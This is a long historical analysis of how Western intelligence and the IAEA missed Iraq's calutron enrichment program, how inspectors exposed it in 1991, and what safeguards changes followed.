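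The search for evidence of enrichment went badly. At Tuwaitha, Iraqis had stripped the suspect buildings, wrecked some of them further after the bombing and scattered rubble from elsewhere over the remains. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) describes a physics laboratory there, building 80, where the Iraqis had removed even a heavy reinforced-concrete floor. Two magnets still lay on a pile of debris. The building had a 7.4-megawatt electricity supply, which seemed too much for the uses Iraq declared: plasma physics, ion sources, making magnets and the future operation of a cyclotron.

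In hindsight, that list nearly describes calutron research, though it doesn't mention uranium. At the time, it could also believably have described an accelerator laboratory, and the team had come looking for centrifuges.

The team visited Tarmiya on 20 May. Iraq said the site made transformers, but its huge electrical load and many identical distribution cabinets did not fit that explanation. The inspectors ruled out centrifuges and missiles. According to Davis and Kay, four of the five major buildings had clearly never held process equipment. When the inspectors left, they were still unsure of the purpose of the fifth, which they called building 33.

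This inspection eliminated the two explanations that had guided everyone since the war. The team also brought home photographs taken on the ground, which became useful within weeks. Kay later said that the inspection "didn't find anything", which understates these results.

### A defector and some buried discs

While the first team was in Iraq, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic separation project. In September, the New York Times reported that he had also said large parts of the nuclear program had survived the bombing and other parts had almost entirely escaped detection. According to the newspaper, the machines were ready to start producing bomb-grade uranium, which was an overstatement because Tarmiya had no working second stage. But the engineer was right about the separation method, and no earlier evidence from Iraq is known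 to have led an agency to identify it.

The second lead came from satellite photographs. In the Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), Kay says American photo interpreters saw Iraqis burying a large amount of material just outside Tuwaitha shortly before the first inspection. They took it for a clean-up after the bombing and did not mention it to the inspectors. As the inspectors were leaving, one interpreter noticed that the Iraqis were digging the objects up again. By chance he had studied another site, outside Baghdad, in the second week of the bombing, and he remembered the same unusual shapes there.

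According to Kay, nobody knew what the objects were, but Iraq had evidently hidden them from inspectors, and they linked Tuwaitha to a site whose purpose was also unknown. During May and early June, analysts watched Iraqis bury, uncover and move large round pieces near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. They counted more than 20 of these pieces on trucks, as well as 50 to 80 other trucks carrying boxes under tarpaulins.

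The defector's account and the satellite images each supplied something the other lacked. The defector could name the technology, but his was a single account of a method that most experts considered obsolete. Davis and Kay recall that some specialists found his account hard to believe even after inspectors had begun to confirm it. The satellite images showed discs at known locations, but a disc several metres across could be part of many machines. If the defector was right, the discs were the poles of calutron magnets.

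Experts who had worked on the American calutrons during the Manhattan Project then examined the first team's photographs of Tarmiya. Thorne says their examination and the new intelligence together gave a far clearer picture, but he does not say who the experts were or exactly what they recognised. The photographs were taken on the ground after the war, and the experts examined them at about the time the information about calutrons surfaced, so they probably confirmed the idea rather than originating it.

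### Abu Ghraib

The second inspection began on 22 June under Maurizio Zifferero, the Italian head of the IAEA's Iraq team, with Kay as one of his deputies. The inspectors wanted to show Iraqi officials the satellite photographs and demand to see the objects, but the American government refused to let them take the pictures to Iraq. Kay heard that President Bush had made the decision himself, but had no direct knowledge of this. The Iraqis said they did not know what the inspectors were talking about, much as the inspectors had expected.

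On 23 June the team went to a military facility at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, where intelligence had located some of the equipment. Guards refused to let them in. Inspectors photographed boxed material through the fence and heard heavy machinery starting up inside. Kay recalls that he and two others drove round the perimeter, climbed onto the roof of their Land Rover to see over the bamboo, then talked their way into a neighbouring air-defence base to take pictures from a rooftop. On 26 June, after protests from the UN, Iraq let the team in, but the site was empty.

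In between, the inspectors learned more from buildings, which Iraq could not move. On 24 June they visited two tall workshops beside Tuwaitha that Iraq called Al Hamath. Their Iraqi escort said mechanics serviced trucks there, but the Iraqis later said it was a machine shop. The workshops had survived the war undamaged, but Iraqis had emptied them and torn out sections of the floor. The buildings also had more electricity and cooling water than either use required. One of the two large cranes was strongly magnetised, and the team concluded that engineers had tested magnets there.

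The team returned to Tarmiya the same day. A transformer factory needs equipment for shaping metal and winding coils, and building 33 had obviously never had any. It had four heavy gantry cranes, more than 100 megawatts of power and a supply of cooled, purified water. Two long platforms about three metres above the floor looked strong enough to carry rows of heavy machines. Another building had equipment for washing objects about the size of a calutron's vacuum chamber, and a rail at a convenient height for moving them. The inspectors concluded that the complex made sense only as an electromagnetic separation plant.

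The inspectors identified the method correctly but misjudged how far Iraq had got. The IAEA reported that Tarmiya had never operated and would have needed another 6 to 18 months, but in fact eight separators had been installed there and had produced enriched uranium. It also reported that Iraq could have made up to 3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at Tuwaitha, where Iraq had made only a tiny fraction of that. The inspectors could infer from the buildings what Iraq had intended to do in them, but with the machines gone they could not reliably tell how much it had done.

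### Fallujah

Advance notice was the inspectors' main problem. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, wanted them to tell Iraq a day or two ahead where they were going, as on an ordinary safeguards visit. Even when they gave only a few hours' warning, Iraq had time to move the equipment. After the failure at Abu Ghraib, Blix recalled Zifferero and part of the team, and Kay took over with five or six people, as he remembered it.

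Intelligence agencies had meanwhile found the equipment again, at a military transport compound in Fallujah. On the evening of 27 June Kay told his Iraqi escorts that the team would go "toward" a base it had visited before. This was true, because the compound lay a little farther along the same road. The next morning Kay's driver crossed the highway median and stopped at the compound's gate. Davis and Kay believe this was the first on-site inspection ever made without notice.

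The guards refused entry, but the commander let inspectors climb a water tower just inside the fence. Within minutes they saw a convoy start up and leave through the back of the compound into the desert. American photo interpreters had assured Kay that there was no rear exit, but there was one too small to show up in the images.

A few inspectors drove about 30 kilometres around the compound, partly through village markets, to intercept the trucks. Kay put the number of trucks at more than 85 and Thorne at nearly a hundred. The Iraqis had left in such a hurry that they had not covered all the cargo. The inspectors photographed coils, magnet poles and vacuum chambers, three of the main components of a calutron. Iraqis fired at the photographers, and plain-clothes security men stopped and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film.

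Iraq then assembled a different convoy at Fallujah and let the inspectors examine it. They took two days to establish that it did not contain what they had photographed.

Anyone could see the close-up photographs of the machine parts, which Iraq had been caught hiding. The earlier evidence was harder to use, because governments could not easily publish a defector's testimony or their satellite images, and Iraq could offer innocent explanations for empty buildings. The IAEA report still noted that final proof of separation would have to come from laboratory samples. Uranium unusually low in uranium-235 would be a first sign, because a calutron leaves such material behind.

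Some of Kay's colleagues still disapproved. He recalls safeguards inspectors in Vienna saying he had endangered them, because other countries would now expect surprise visits. He thinks he would have lost his job if he had come back with nothing.

### When Iraq first admitted the program

At one point Davis and Kay date Iraq's first admission to May 1991, probably by mistake. The UN papers rule out that date, and so does Davis and Kay's own narrative, in which Iraq declares its enrichment programs only after the chase at Fallujah.

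After Fallujah, the UN sent a high-level delegation, including Blix, to Baghdad. Iraqi officials said equipment from their Atomic Energy Commission had gone to the army, which was to destroy it or use it for reconstruction. On 4 July the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, complained that Iraq had still not specified the nuclear items. Saddam Hussein answered the next day that a list would be ready by the evening of 7 July or the following morning. Pérez de Cuéllar passed both messages to the Security Council in *Lettre datée du 5 juillet 1991, adressée au Président* (1991).

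Iraq admitted to the calutrons in a letter from its foreign minister dated 7 July. The attached lists covered equipment for electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment. Thorne says the leader of the third inspection team received the lists that day. Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Al-Anbari (1991), says in *Lettre datée du 15 juillet 1991, adressée au Secrétaire général* that the team leader received them on 8 July, a few hours after the minister had sent the letter.

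The lists did not show where the equipment had been. Perricos, who led the third team, asked for the locations, and on 13 July Iraq replied in writing that much of the equipment had been at Tarmiya and in building 80 at Tuwaitha. The next day Iraq named the places where it had been made. Al-Anbari insisted that these papers only clarified the first letter and that Iraq had not produced them under threat. This is hard to accept, because the Security Council had been pressing Iraq for a full account since the chase at Fallujah.

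Iraq's declaration gave inspectors information they could not have gotten from the empty halls. Iraq led them to equipment buried across the desert, including magnets that someone had tried to blow up, but the iron was too thick. Iraq also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported to the IAEA. The third inspection team confirmed that Ash Sharqat was to be a copy of Tarmiya.

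### From enrichment to a weapon

Iraq continued to deny that it had wanted a bomb. During the fourth inspection, in late July and early August, Jafar said that the project was meant to give Iraq its own reactor fuel and that Iraq would eventually have declared it. According to the IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA* (1991), Jafar conceded that the program's potential for making weapons was obvious. The team also got Iraq to acknowledge that it had deliberately misled the third inspection team at least once. But the inspectors could not establish that Iraq had done any weapons work.

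Jafar may have given the inspectors a strong hint. Late one night during this inspection, Kay's second mission, Jafar remarked that Iraq could have built a bomb if it had wanted to, and explained in technical detail how it would have done so. Kay thought that Jafar could only have learned some of this by doing the work, and that he let it slip out of pride. This is Kay's recollection nine years later, and an impression formed in conversation is not proof, but the inspectors learned from the remarks where to press next.

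They got the proof in September, when Kay returned with 45 specialists to look for the program's records. Iraq had given the program the cover name Petrochemical-3 and had been moving its records since inspections began. At a design centre in Baghdad on 23 September, the team found calculations for an implosion bomb and reports on experiments with its explosives and firing system. The next morning it found procurement and personnel files in buildings next to the headquarters of Iraq's internal security service, across the street from hotels where inspectors had stayed for months.

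Inspectors left the building with papers and computer disks hidden in their clothes. Iraqi forces then held the team in the car park for four days. There, the inspectors read some documents to headquarters over a satellite telephone and photographed others. Both sides eventually agreed to copy the documents, and about 70,000 pages went to Vienna.

The inspectors were again acting on a tip. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that a recent defector had identified the office building and the room. The defector was one of at least three Iraqis with detailed knowledge of the program who had fled to allied intelligence agencies since the war. Davis and Kay say only that the target had been known for some time, which is compatible with a late tip about the exact room.

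The papers let inspectors check Iraqi statements. Until then, the IAEA had depended on what officials chose to tell it about how well the calutrons worked, who had supplied the equipment and what the uranium was for. The internal progress reports showed that the separators had run far worse than Jafar had suggested. On 14 October, Iraq finally acknowledged research towards a bomb. A week later it admitted that it had built a site called Al Atheer partly for that work. A United Nations report describes Iraq's written acknowledgement to the inspectors that month as "formal though incomplete".

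### Who found it

The inspectors proved that the program existed, but they probably would not have found it without help. They went to Abu Ghraib and Fallujah because intelligence agencies had tracked the equipment there. The defector's account had given the inspectors reason to think the equipment mattered, and without that account they might have kept puzzling over the transformers at Tarmiya.

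The defector probably contributed most to identifying the method. Satellite images were the most useful source for finding the hardware, but only once analysts knew what to look for. Analysts had photographs of Tarmiya during the war but misread them, and they also saw the discs being buried but dismissed them.

Kay, who defended working closely with the agencies, said that much of their information was "simply wrong". The written directions to the Fallujah compound put landmarks on the wrong side of the road. Kay responded by briefing the agencies after each mission so that the inspectors' discoveries would improve the next set of leads. The first team's photographs of Tarmiya are a good example of how this could work.

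Inspectors came to depend less on tips as they learned more. The fourth team visited 22 sites, 14 of them for the first time. UNSCOM, which chose sites partly from intelligence, had designated only five of the new ones, so most of the others presumably came from Iraq's declarations and the work of earlier teams. The team's visits included Al Furat, a complex south of Baghdad meant for making centrifuges. The coalition had not bombed it because, according to a Pentagon spokesman, it had passed for a general industrial site (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Analysts had therefore missed the main factory even for centrifuges, the technology they expected.

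Iraq's efforts to hide the program helped expose it. Tarmiya first drew attention because its staff rushed to empty it, and the discs drew attention because Iraqis dug them up and moved them. If Iraq had left the discs buried, the interpreters might never have thought about them again. But the concealment also nearly worked. At Abu Ghraib, a three-day delay gave Iraq enough time to empty the site.

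### What might have stayed hidden

Without the war, the IAEA would have kept visiting the same few buildings at Tuwaitha twice a year. An engineer might still have defected, but the agency that debriefed him would have had no quick way to check his story. Iraq could have refused a special inspection, and the dispute would have given Iraq far more time to clear a site than it had at Abu Ghraib.

The calutrons might not have stayed secret forever. A full hall at Tarmiya would have given off heat that satellites might have detected, and Jafar said that Iraq meant to declare the project one day. But the last large separators were scheduled for early 1993, so if the machines worked, either warning could have come when Iraq was already close to having enough uranium for a bomb.

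Without Resolution 687, the war would have set the program back but not revealed what it was. Bombing wrecked the halls at Tarmiya, but Iraq had already moved much of the equipment, and the scientists survived. Al Furat was intact. The Pentagon said that air attacks had "neutralized" Al Atheer, but Kay recalled that planners had spared the main building because Iraq had made it look unfinished, and had bombed the cafeteria instead. He thought work at the site could easily have resumed.

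Western governments would also have had little reason to worry. In late April 1991, the Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that Iraq would not produce its own bomb until the next century, but the forecast left out the calutrons. The agency would have been much less likely to learn about them if Iraq had not had to hide them from inspectors.

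## Why it was missed: the explanations tested

Iraq ran its two main enrichment programs under the same government and the same safeguards agreement. Outsiders noticed the centrifuges but missed the calutrons, although Iraq had put far more effort into the calutrons. Any explanation of the failure has to account for that difference. American policy towards Iraq, for example, affected both programs, so it may explain why governments knew too little about Iraq in general, but not why they missed the calutrons in particular.

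### The expected route

The usual explanation is that analysts had dismissed calutrons as slow and inefficient, as the New York Times reported in 1991. According to an article from the Middle East Policy Council, a Washington research group, intelligence agencies also assumed that satellites and electronic surveillance would reveal such a large plant early, since it would use so much power. Together, these beliefs were hard to correct, because an analyst who was sure of spotting a calutron plant could take the lack of any sighting as evidence that there was none.

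Davis and Kay also blame the IAEA and independent experts, and there is written evidence against the experts. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* quotes a 1983 book on enrichment by Allan Krass and colleagues, which called the calutron "no longer a viable process" for producing enriched uranium but also said that electromagnetic methods were "again under serious consideration". According to *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer, 2001), unpublished American studies of the late 1970s had concluded that a country could secretly use calutrons to turn low-enriched uranium into highly enriched uranium. Some specialists therefore took calutrons seriously a decade before the war, but there is no sign that their view reached the people who wrote the estimates on Iraq.

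If analysts missed the program because they dismissed calutrons, we would expect them to have had evidence of calutrons and misread it. This probably happened at least twice. In 1990 American officials blocked a shipment of vacuum pumps and assumed that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. During the war, coalition analysts studied photographs of Tarmiya and suspected centrifuges or missiles. Both mistakes came after Iraq had been working on calutrons for at least eight years.

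A preoccupation with centrifuges can't explain the first five of those years, because Iraq did not start its centrifuge program until 1987. Before then, American analysts mainly expected Iraq to use a reactor. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a top-secret American assessment, found no identifiable weapons program. It concluded that Iraq's only chance of making bomb material by the late 1980s or early 1990s was to produce plutonium in reactors. The released text does not mention calutrons, which by then had been Iraq's first choice for about 18 months.

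The 1983 assessment mentioned one enrichment method, laser separation, although its analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to get bomb material that way in the foreseeable future. They included it because Iraq was trying to buy lasers and had asked Italy for help. The released text does not mention gaseous diffusion, a proven method that Iraqi scientists were working on at Tuwaitha, where the project eventually filled three large buildings. In these two cases, Iraq's attempts to buy equipment seem to have influenced analysts more than the merits of the method. Two cases from a heavily redacted document are thin evidence, but they suggest that the calutron program was missed less because of low opinions of calutrons than because nobody had noticed Iraq shopping for them.

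### Few informants and a watch on special goods

Six days after the Israeli raid on Osirak, Robert McFarlane of the US State Department sent questions for the intelligence agencies to answer within days. *Iraqi Nuclear Program* (McFarlane, 1981) asked whether Iraq had tried to get suppliers to provide nuclear equipment or materials outside safeguards, and whether it had sought equipment "specifically optimized" for producing weapons-usable material. These were sensible questions, but an agency that knew about every order of iron, copper and power supplies for the calutrons could still have answered no to both, because the goods were ordinary.

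The United States also had few other ways to learn about a program like Iraq's. Holloway, in *Nuclear intelligence history begs policy questions for CISAC reviewer*, summarises the methods in Jeffrey Richelson's *Spying on the Bomb*, a history of American nuclear intelligence. Aircraft collected radioactive debris from nuclear tests, and a network of stations recorded the tremors. Neither could reveal much about a country that had never tested a bomb. That left satellites, which could photograph a building but not what was happening inside it. Holloway concludes from Richelson's account that spies and intercepted messages mattered much less than these technical methods. Richelson blames the intelligence agencies' mind-set for one or two failures, but Holloway complains that he does not develop the point.

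The big discoveries followed the arrival of new informants, as we would expect if a shortage of informants was the problem. An engineer who fled in May 1991 identified the calutrons, another defector helped inspectors find the weapon documents that September, and Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995 forced Iraq to disclose much more about its centrifuges.

Western agencies might have found informants earlier among the Iraqis who studied abroad. The CIA's *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs, and Options* (1979) contains a report that Iraq planned to send scientists to the West posing as victims of political persecution. They were to work at nuclear facilities and return once they had enough experience. Albright and O'Neill describe student networks in the United States, run by Iraqi intelligence, that gave the program access to university and laboratory libraries. The Middle East Policy Council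 says that France and Italy together hosted about 400 Iraqi trainees, and that no official approached any of them about their work. For months during the inspections, Kay dealt with a senior Iraqi scientist who had earned all his degrees in the United States and then worked at an American nuclear power plant. Nobody could find a photograph of him or even basic information about him.

Governments could have tracked people whatever enrichment method Iraq had chosen, though a list of students would not have revealed which method it was. Tracking controlled goods worked only for methods that needed them, and calutrons needed few such goods but a great many trained people.

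### Iraqi concealment

Kay described Iraq's methods of concealment in a 1995 article on denial and deception, which the Middle East Policy Council quotes at length. He listed buildings inside other buildings at Tuwaitha, hidden power and water supplies at Tarmiya, and low security there to make the site look unimportant. He also said that Iraq made Ash Sharqat look different from Tarmiya, cut emissions from its sites and put facilities underground. Kay thought the Iraqis understood fairly accurately what American sensors could detect and how experts would interpret the results. They may have learned some of this from the United States, which passed satellite intelligence to Baghdad during the war with Iran.

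Some of Kay's examples, such as the scattered buildings at Ash Sharqat and the missing fences at Tarmiya, may owe more to circumstance than to deliberate deception. Inspectors who have just uncovered a huge secret are likely to think that everything that misled people was planned. Kay's list also conflicts with Hamza's account that Saddam built no underground sites, because Iraqi officials knew that satellites were good at finding them.

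Iraq's concealment of Tarmiya was not good enough to explain the failure, because it did not fool people who knew what they were looking for. The inspectors who arrived in June 1991 with calutrons in mind soon recognised the plant, although Iraq had removed the machines. They could walk through the halls, which satellite analysts could not do, but the site's 175-megawatt substation had always stood in the open. Burying the cables made it harder to see where the power went but did not hide how much there was. Iraq's precautions worked well against analysts who judged a site by its fences and air defences, but would have worked less well against someone looking for a site with too much electricity.

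### The limits on the IAEA

If the IAEA missed the calutrons because its mandate was narrow, it should also have missed other undeclared work, even on methods it understood well, and it did. Safeguards concentrated on reactors and their fuel, yet Iraqis at Tuwaitha secretly separated about six grams of plutonium. According to Davis and Kay, they made half of it by putting uranium into a model fuel bundle that the Soviet Union had supplied for display. The other half came from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards.

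Iraq knew how inspectors worked because one of its physicists, Abdul-Wahid Al-Saji, had served as an IAEA inspector. Hamza says Iraqi staff spent days rehearsing answers before a visit and then led the inspectors along fixed paths that kept them away from the secret buildings. The IAEA learned of many of those buildings only after the war, when it received aerial photographs.

Even an inspector who strongly suspected calutrons could not have entered building 80 to check. Davis and Kay's criticism of the IAEA for overlooking the method is therefore less convincing than their criticism of national agencies. Governments also gave the IAEA no grounds for a special inspection. Jon Jennekens, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, complained that the Americans and British had arrested people in a sting over precision timing devices for Iraq without passing on what they knew.

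The IAEA's mandate almost completely explains why the agency missed the program, but it doesn't explain why the CIA and the British agencies did, since they did not need Iraq's permission to look.

### American policy towards Iraq

The United States favoured Iraq in its war with Iran during the 1980s, and Davis and Kay suggest that this may have made things easier for Iraq. Officials who wanted good relations with Baghdad had little reason to look for problems there. Albright wrote in 1993 that Western governments did not aggressively pursue leads about Iraq's nuclear work, and that their agencies knew enough before the invasion of Kuwait to justify some kind of intervention. The Commerce Department's export licences for Iraq support this view.

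The period after the invasion of Kuwait suggests that political reluctance was not the main obstacle to finding the calutrons. From August 1990 the United States and Britain were preparing for war with Iraq and had every reason to find its nuclear sites, yet more than five months later they had not discovered the calutrons. The JIC still assumed that Iraq was using only centrifuges, and in January 1991 the coalition's list of targets contained just two nuclear sites.

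Politics may still have done lasting damage before then. Recruiting informants takes years, and a government that started recruiting them in August 1990 could hardly have had one inside Tarmiya by January 1991. But Israel had no reason to be lenient towards Iraq. It complained about the many buildings at Tuwaitha, and nothing in the Middle East Policy Council's account suggests that Israel knew some of them contained calutrons.

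The American tilt therefore helps explain why governments tolerated Iraq's purchases and told the IAEA so little, but it does little to explain why analysts failed to recognise the method.

### The centrifuge program as counter-evidence

Analysts expected centrifuges but still missed much of the centrifuge program, which seriously weakens the explanation that they failed because they expected the wrong technology. In 1989 and 1990 American agencies knew of only two nuclear sites in Iraq, and neither was a centrifuge site. The coalition did not bomb Al Furat, the main centrifuge factory. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Background on Al Furat as Envisioned by Iraq in the 1980s* explains that the site had been a mechanical training centre, with many buildings that Iraq could adapt. A satellite analyst would have seen relatively little new construction there.

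Much of the foreign help also escaped notice. Anees Wadi, an Iraqi expatriate, and Roy Ricks, a British businessman, ran a company in Britain that spent about £1.25 million on 75 items for Iraq's diffusion and early centrifuge work, according to exportcontrols.info. German specialists had taken secret centrifuge drawings to Baghdad in 1988. Yet in July 1992, after a year of inspections, Davis and Kay could say only that foreigners had "possibly" given active assistance.

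The amount of material surprised even the inspectors. Davis and Kay list enough aluminium tubing for 2,500 centrifuge casings and enough magnet parts for 10,000 motors. Kay later wrote that Iraq had acquired the material and much of the equipment for 20,000 centrifuges, which is hard to reconcile with tubing for only 2,500 casings. But all these figures far exceed the handful of experimental machines that outside experts had in mind in 1990.

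Rashdiya, the program's headquarters, stayed secret the longest. FAS's *Center for Engineering Design* places it in a former water research building on a tourist island north of Baghdad. Inspectors soon went there, and a United Nations report from early 1992 lists it among the sites where they had done follow-up work. Although they knew the method, had a legal right of entry and had visited the building, they did not get Iraq to admit what it had been until Kamel defected in August 1995. Iraq then also handed over nearly 20 tonnes of maraging steel and enough carbon fibre for more than a thousand centrifuges.

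Expecting calutrons would therefore not have been enough to expose Tarmiya, but it would have helped, because people who know of a method can search for it. German customs officers stopped centrifuge parts in 1990 because they knew what such parts were for. In 1992 Davis and Kay noticed that the centrifuges Iraq had surrendered were too crude for the materials it had imported, and suspected that it was hiding another facility. They were right that Iraq was holding something back, and they could make the comparison only because they knew what a centrifuge program requires. Before May 1991 nobody could make such a comparison for calutrons. Once the defector named the method, inspectors worked out what Tarmiya was in about a month.

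If Western analysts had considered calutrons in the 1980s, they would probably have learned that a program existed and roughly what it needed, but too little about its size and location, as happened with the centrifuges. They might have done somewhat better, because a calutron plant is much harder to hide than a centrifuge workshop on a tourist island.

### Gsponer's claim that governments knew

Andre Gsponer disputes that there was an intelligence failure. He argues that an Iraqi engineer's questions about a magnet at CERN in 1979 revealed Iraq's plan, that nobody heeded the warnings, and that Western governments must have known about the calutrons long before the war.

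He had good technical reasons to guess that the engineer was interested in enrichment. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge arranged its magnets and separation tanks in closed ovals, which saved steel and reduced magnetic losses. The CERN magnet took the same idea further. In cross-section it looked like an orange with alternate slices removed, and each of its six gaps could have held a calutron tank.

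The physicist in charge of the magnet confirmed the visit to the Journal de Genève in 1995. Hamza later told Albright and O'Neill that Iraq had collected magnet-design software from CERN in the 1970s for its calutrons, and that Jafar had brought a whole library of it home in 1974. Hamza is not always reliable, but his account supports Gsponer's on this point.

But an interest in calutrons does not show that Iraq already planned to build them. Jafar's manuscript, which *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* quotes, also dates the choice of calutrons to late 1981. Jafar may have wanted to present the program as a response to the Israeli raid, but Gsponer offers no document from 1979 that shows a decision.

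Gsponer's account also grew over time. In 1995 he described a visit by one engineer. He mentioned that Jafar had been an Iraqi army officer, but said nothing could be concluded from this because military service was compulsory. By 2001, Gsponer was writing that Iraqi engineers had approached the physicist "repeatedly", and he cited the presence of a "high-ranking" Iraqi officer at CERN as evidence that Jafar had military connections. Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate at CERN, went too far in the other direction when he dismissed Gsponer's stories about military use of CERN as "pure invention".

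The claim about ignored warnings is weaker. The chapter that Gsponer cut from his 1980 conference paper had one sentence about Iraq, which noted the country's strong interest in large-magnet technology. Only several scientists and disarmament researchers received the full draft. Three journals rejected the shortened paper. In 1982 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sent him proofs of a commentary but never printed it. He suspected censorship, but the passage he thought sensitive was about accelerators, not Iraq. By his own account, none of his publications before the war explicitly mentioned what he knew about Iraq, so editors and diplomats had no such warning from him to ignore.

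He infers that governments knew about the program. He doubts that a program costing billions of dollars and employing thousands of people could have stayed hidden, and finds it suspicious that two defectors supplied the most important discoveries. He also points to President Bush's statements before the war that Iraq was months from a bomb. In his view, governments may have let the program grow until it could justify the use of force.

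The secret papers of the time contradict him. Bush's estimate of a few months referred to reactor fuel that Iraq already had, not to a hidden enrichment plant. The JIC's September 1990 timetable, which assumed only centrifuges, was secret advice to ministers. A government that wanted to mislead the public would have had no need to mislead its own ministers. It would also have wanted to bomb Tarmiya at once, but the first hit there was by chance.

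These documents make it very unlikely that the British or American government as a whole knew about the calutrons. They do not rule out a forgotten report in some agency's files, and many American papers remain heavily redacted. Gsponer's reaction supports this conclusion. He had guessed in 1979 that Iraq was interested in calutrons, but during the Gulf War he still did not think that Iraq could have made much progress towards a bomb, because he assumed that people would have known about it for a long time. The news of July 1991 was "a terrible shock" to him.

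His broader complaint is better founded. Governments did know that Iraq was trying to get a bomb, and for years they did little to stop it.

### What an analyst could have concluded in 1989

In 1989 the available evidence pointed to centrifuges, so it was reasonable for an analyst to call them Iraq's most likely route. Calutrons look obvious in hindsight. In RMI's *Lessons from Iraq* (1991), a letter drafted within days of Iraq's admission, the energy analyst Amory Lovins accused American experts of thinking about how they would make a bomb and not about how Iraq could. The criticism was fair, but Lovins also counted some 20 known routes to a bomb, too many for any agency to watch closely. He argued that Iraq had sensibly preferred a crude method to a sophisticated one, but the August version of the letter acknowledges in a footnote that inspectors had since found a centrifuge factory.

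Other commentators, having just learned that they had underestimated Iraq, were quick to overestimate it. On 16 July an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1991) said that knowledgeable people now believed Iraq would have tested a bomb before the end of the year. The calutrons were in fact years away from producing enough uranium for one.

Even without hindsight, an analyst could have considered calutrons unlikely but possible, since Iraq could get the designs, parts and electricity. How much this would have mattered depends on what else the analyst learned, as an example with invented numbers shows.

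Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Iraq is building calutrons, and then hears that a Finnish company has sold Iraq hundreds of tonnes of hollow copper conductor. Suppose also that such a purchase is ten times as likely if Iraq is building calutrons as if it is not. The odds rise from 5:95 to 50:95, a probability of about 34 percent, which gives the analyst a good reason to look for large substations. An analyst who starts at 0.1 percent reaches only about 1 percent after the same news, and probably turns to something else. If nobody reports the copper, the first analyst stays at 5 percent and has no particular place to look.

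It is hard to say whether the dismissal of calutrons or the lack of reporting did more harm. Correcting either one alone would have achieved little, and centrifuges were both the method that analysts expected and the one whose parts were on control lists. The evidence suggests that the lack of reporting mattered more for most of the 1980s, when analysts had very little information to interpret. The dismissal probably mattered more from 1990, when they had the vacuum pumps and then the photographs of Tarmiya as evidence.

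The defensible conclusion in 1989 was that Iraq was probably working on centrifuges and might also be using an undetected method that could produce a bomb sooner. An analyst could not reasonably have concluded that Iraq was building calutrons. The CIA and other agencies had acknowledged similar uncertainty in the 1979 memorandum, calling their evidence fragmentary and their judgements largely speculative. They expected Iraq to prefer a secret program, and thought it could produce several warheads before anyone discovered the program.

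## New monitoring rules, and the opposite error in 2002

After 1991, governments and the IAEA began closing the gaps in monitoring that had let Iraq hide its calutrons. The new rules made a secret enrichment program much harder to run in a country that accepts them. Intelligence analysts resolved not to underestimate Iraq again, which contributed to a second failure in 2002, when most American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding the nuclear program that had ended in 1991.

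### Control lists and earlier notice

In April 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on its first list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. The list covers electromagnetic separators with a total beam current of 50 milliamperes or more, and a single ion source in Iraq's R100 prototypes produced more than that. It also covers large vacuum pumps and very steady high-voltage power supplies. Sales of these goods now leave licence records, which Iraq's purchases for its calutrons did not leave.

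The group's other list, of equipment made specially for nuclear use, now includes ion sources, collectors and magnet poles more than two metres across. Some of Iraq's purchases, such as the rough iron castings and the hollow copper conductor, might still fall outside both lists. Many governments have therefore added "catch-all" rules, which can cover any item. These help only once somebody is suspicious, because they require a licence only if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that the buyer wants the item for a nuclear weapons program.

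In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors asked states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under that rule Iraq would have had to declare both Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat in 1987. The Board also reaffirmed that the IAEA could request special inspections at undeclared sites. From 1993 many governments voluntarily reported their exports of nuclear equipment to the IAEA.

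The IAEA had kept its distance from intelligence agencies before 1991, but it soon used their evidence in North Korea. In 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two places where North Korea might have hidden the waste. Hans Blix showed them to the Board in February 1993 and requested a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA had obtained the kind of evidence it lacked in Iraq, but it still could not compel a country to admit its inspectors.

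### Environmental sampling

An inspector takes an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a cotton cloth. A laboratory then searches the cloth for specks of uranium too small to see and measures the share of uranium-235 in each one. It uses a mass spectrometer, the kind of instrument that Lawrence scaled up into the calutron. The IAEA began using the method routinely in 1996.

Sampling can detect enrichment by any method, so inspectors don't need to guess which kind of machine was used. Natural uranium has almost exactly the same share of uranium-235 everywhere on Earth, and every enrichment plant turns it into one material with a larger share and another with a smaller share. Some of this material escapes as dust whenever workers open or connect equipment, as they must after every run of a calutron.

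A single speck can be enough to reveal enrichment. A particle of uranium oxide one micrometre across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms, of which about 90 million are uranium-235 if the uranium is natural. An instrument that registers only one atom in a thousand would count about 90,000 atoms of uranium-235, with a random error of roughly the square root of the count, 300 atoms, or about 0.3 percent. In a similar speck of Tarmiya's product, at 4 percent uranium-235, it would count about 500,000.

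But the speck does not show where the uranium was enriched. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Iranian centrifuge sites. Iran said they had come in on second-hand parts from abroad, and in 2005 the IAEA concluded that its evidence tended to support this for most of the particles. Inspectors also need to know roughly where to take samples. The IAEA may sample air, soil or water across a wide area only after the Board has approved the procedure.

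### The Additional Protocol

The Board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in May 1997. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes it as an agreement with an individual state that adds to the IAEA's existing inspection rights. The protocol gives inspectors access to more information and places, so they can look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones.

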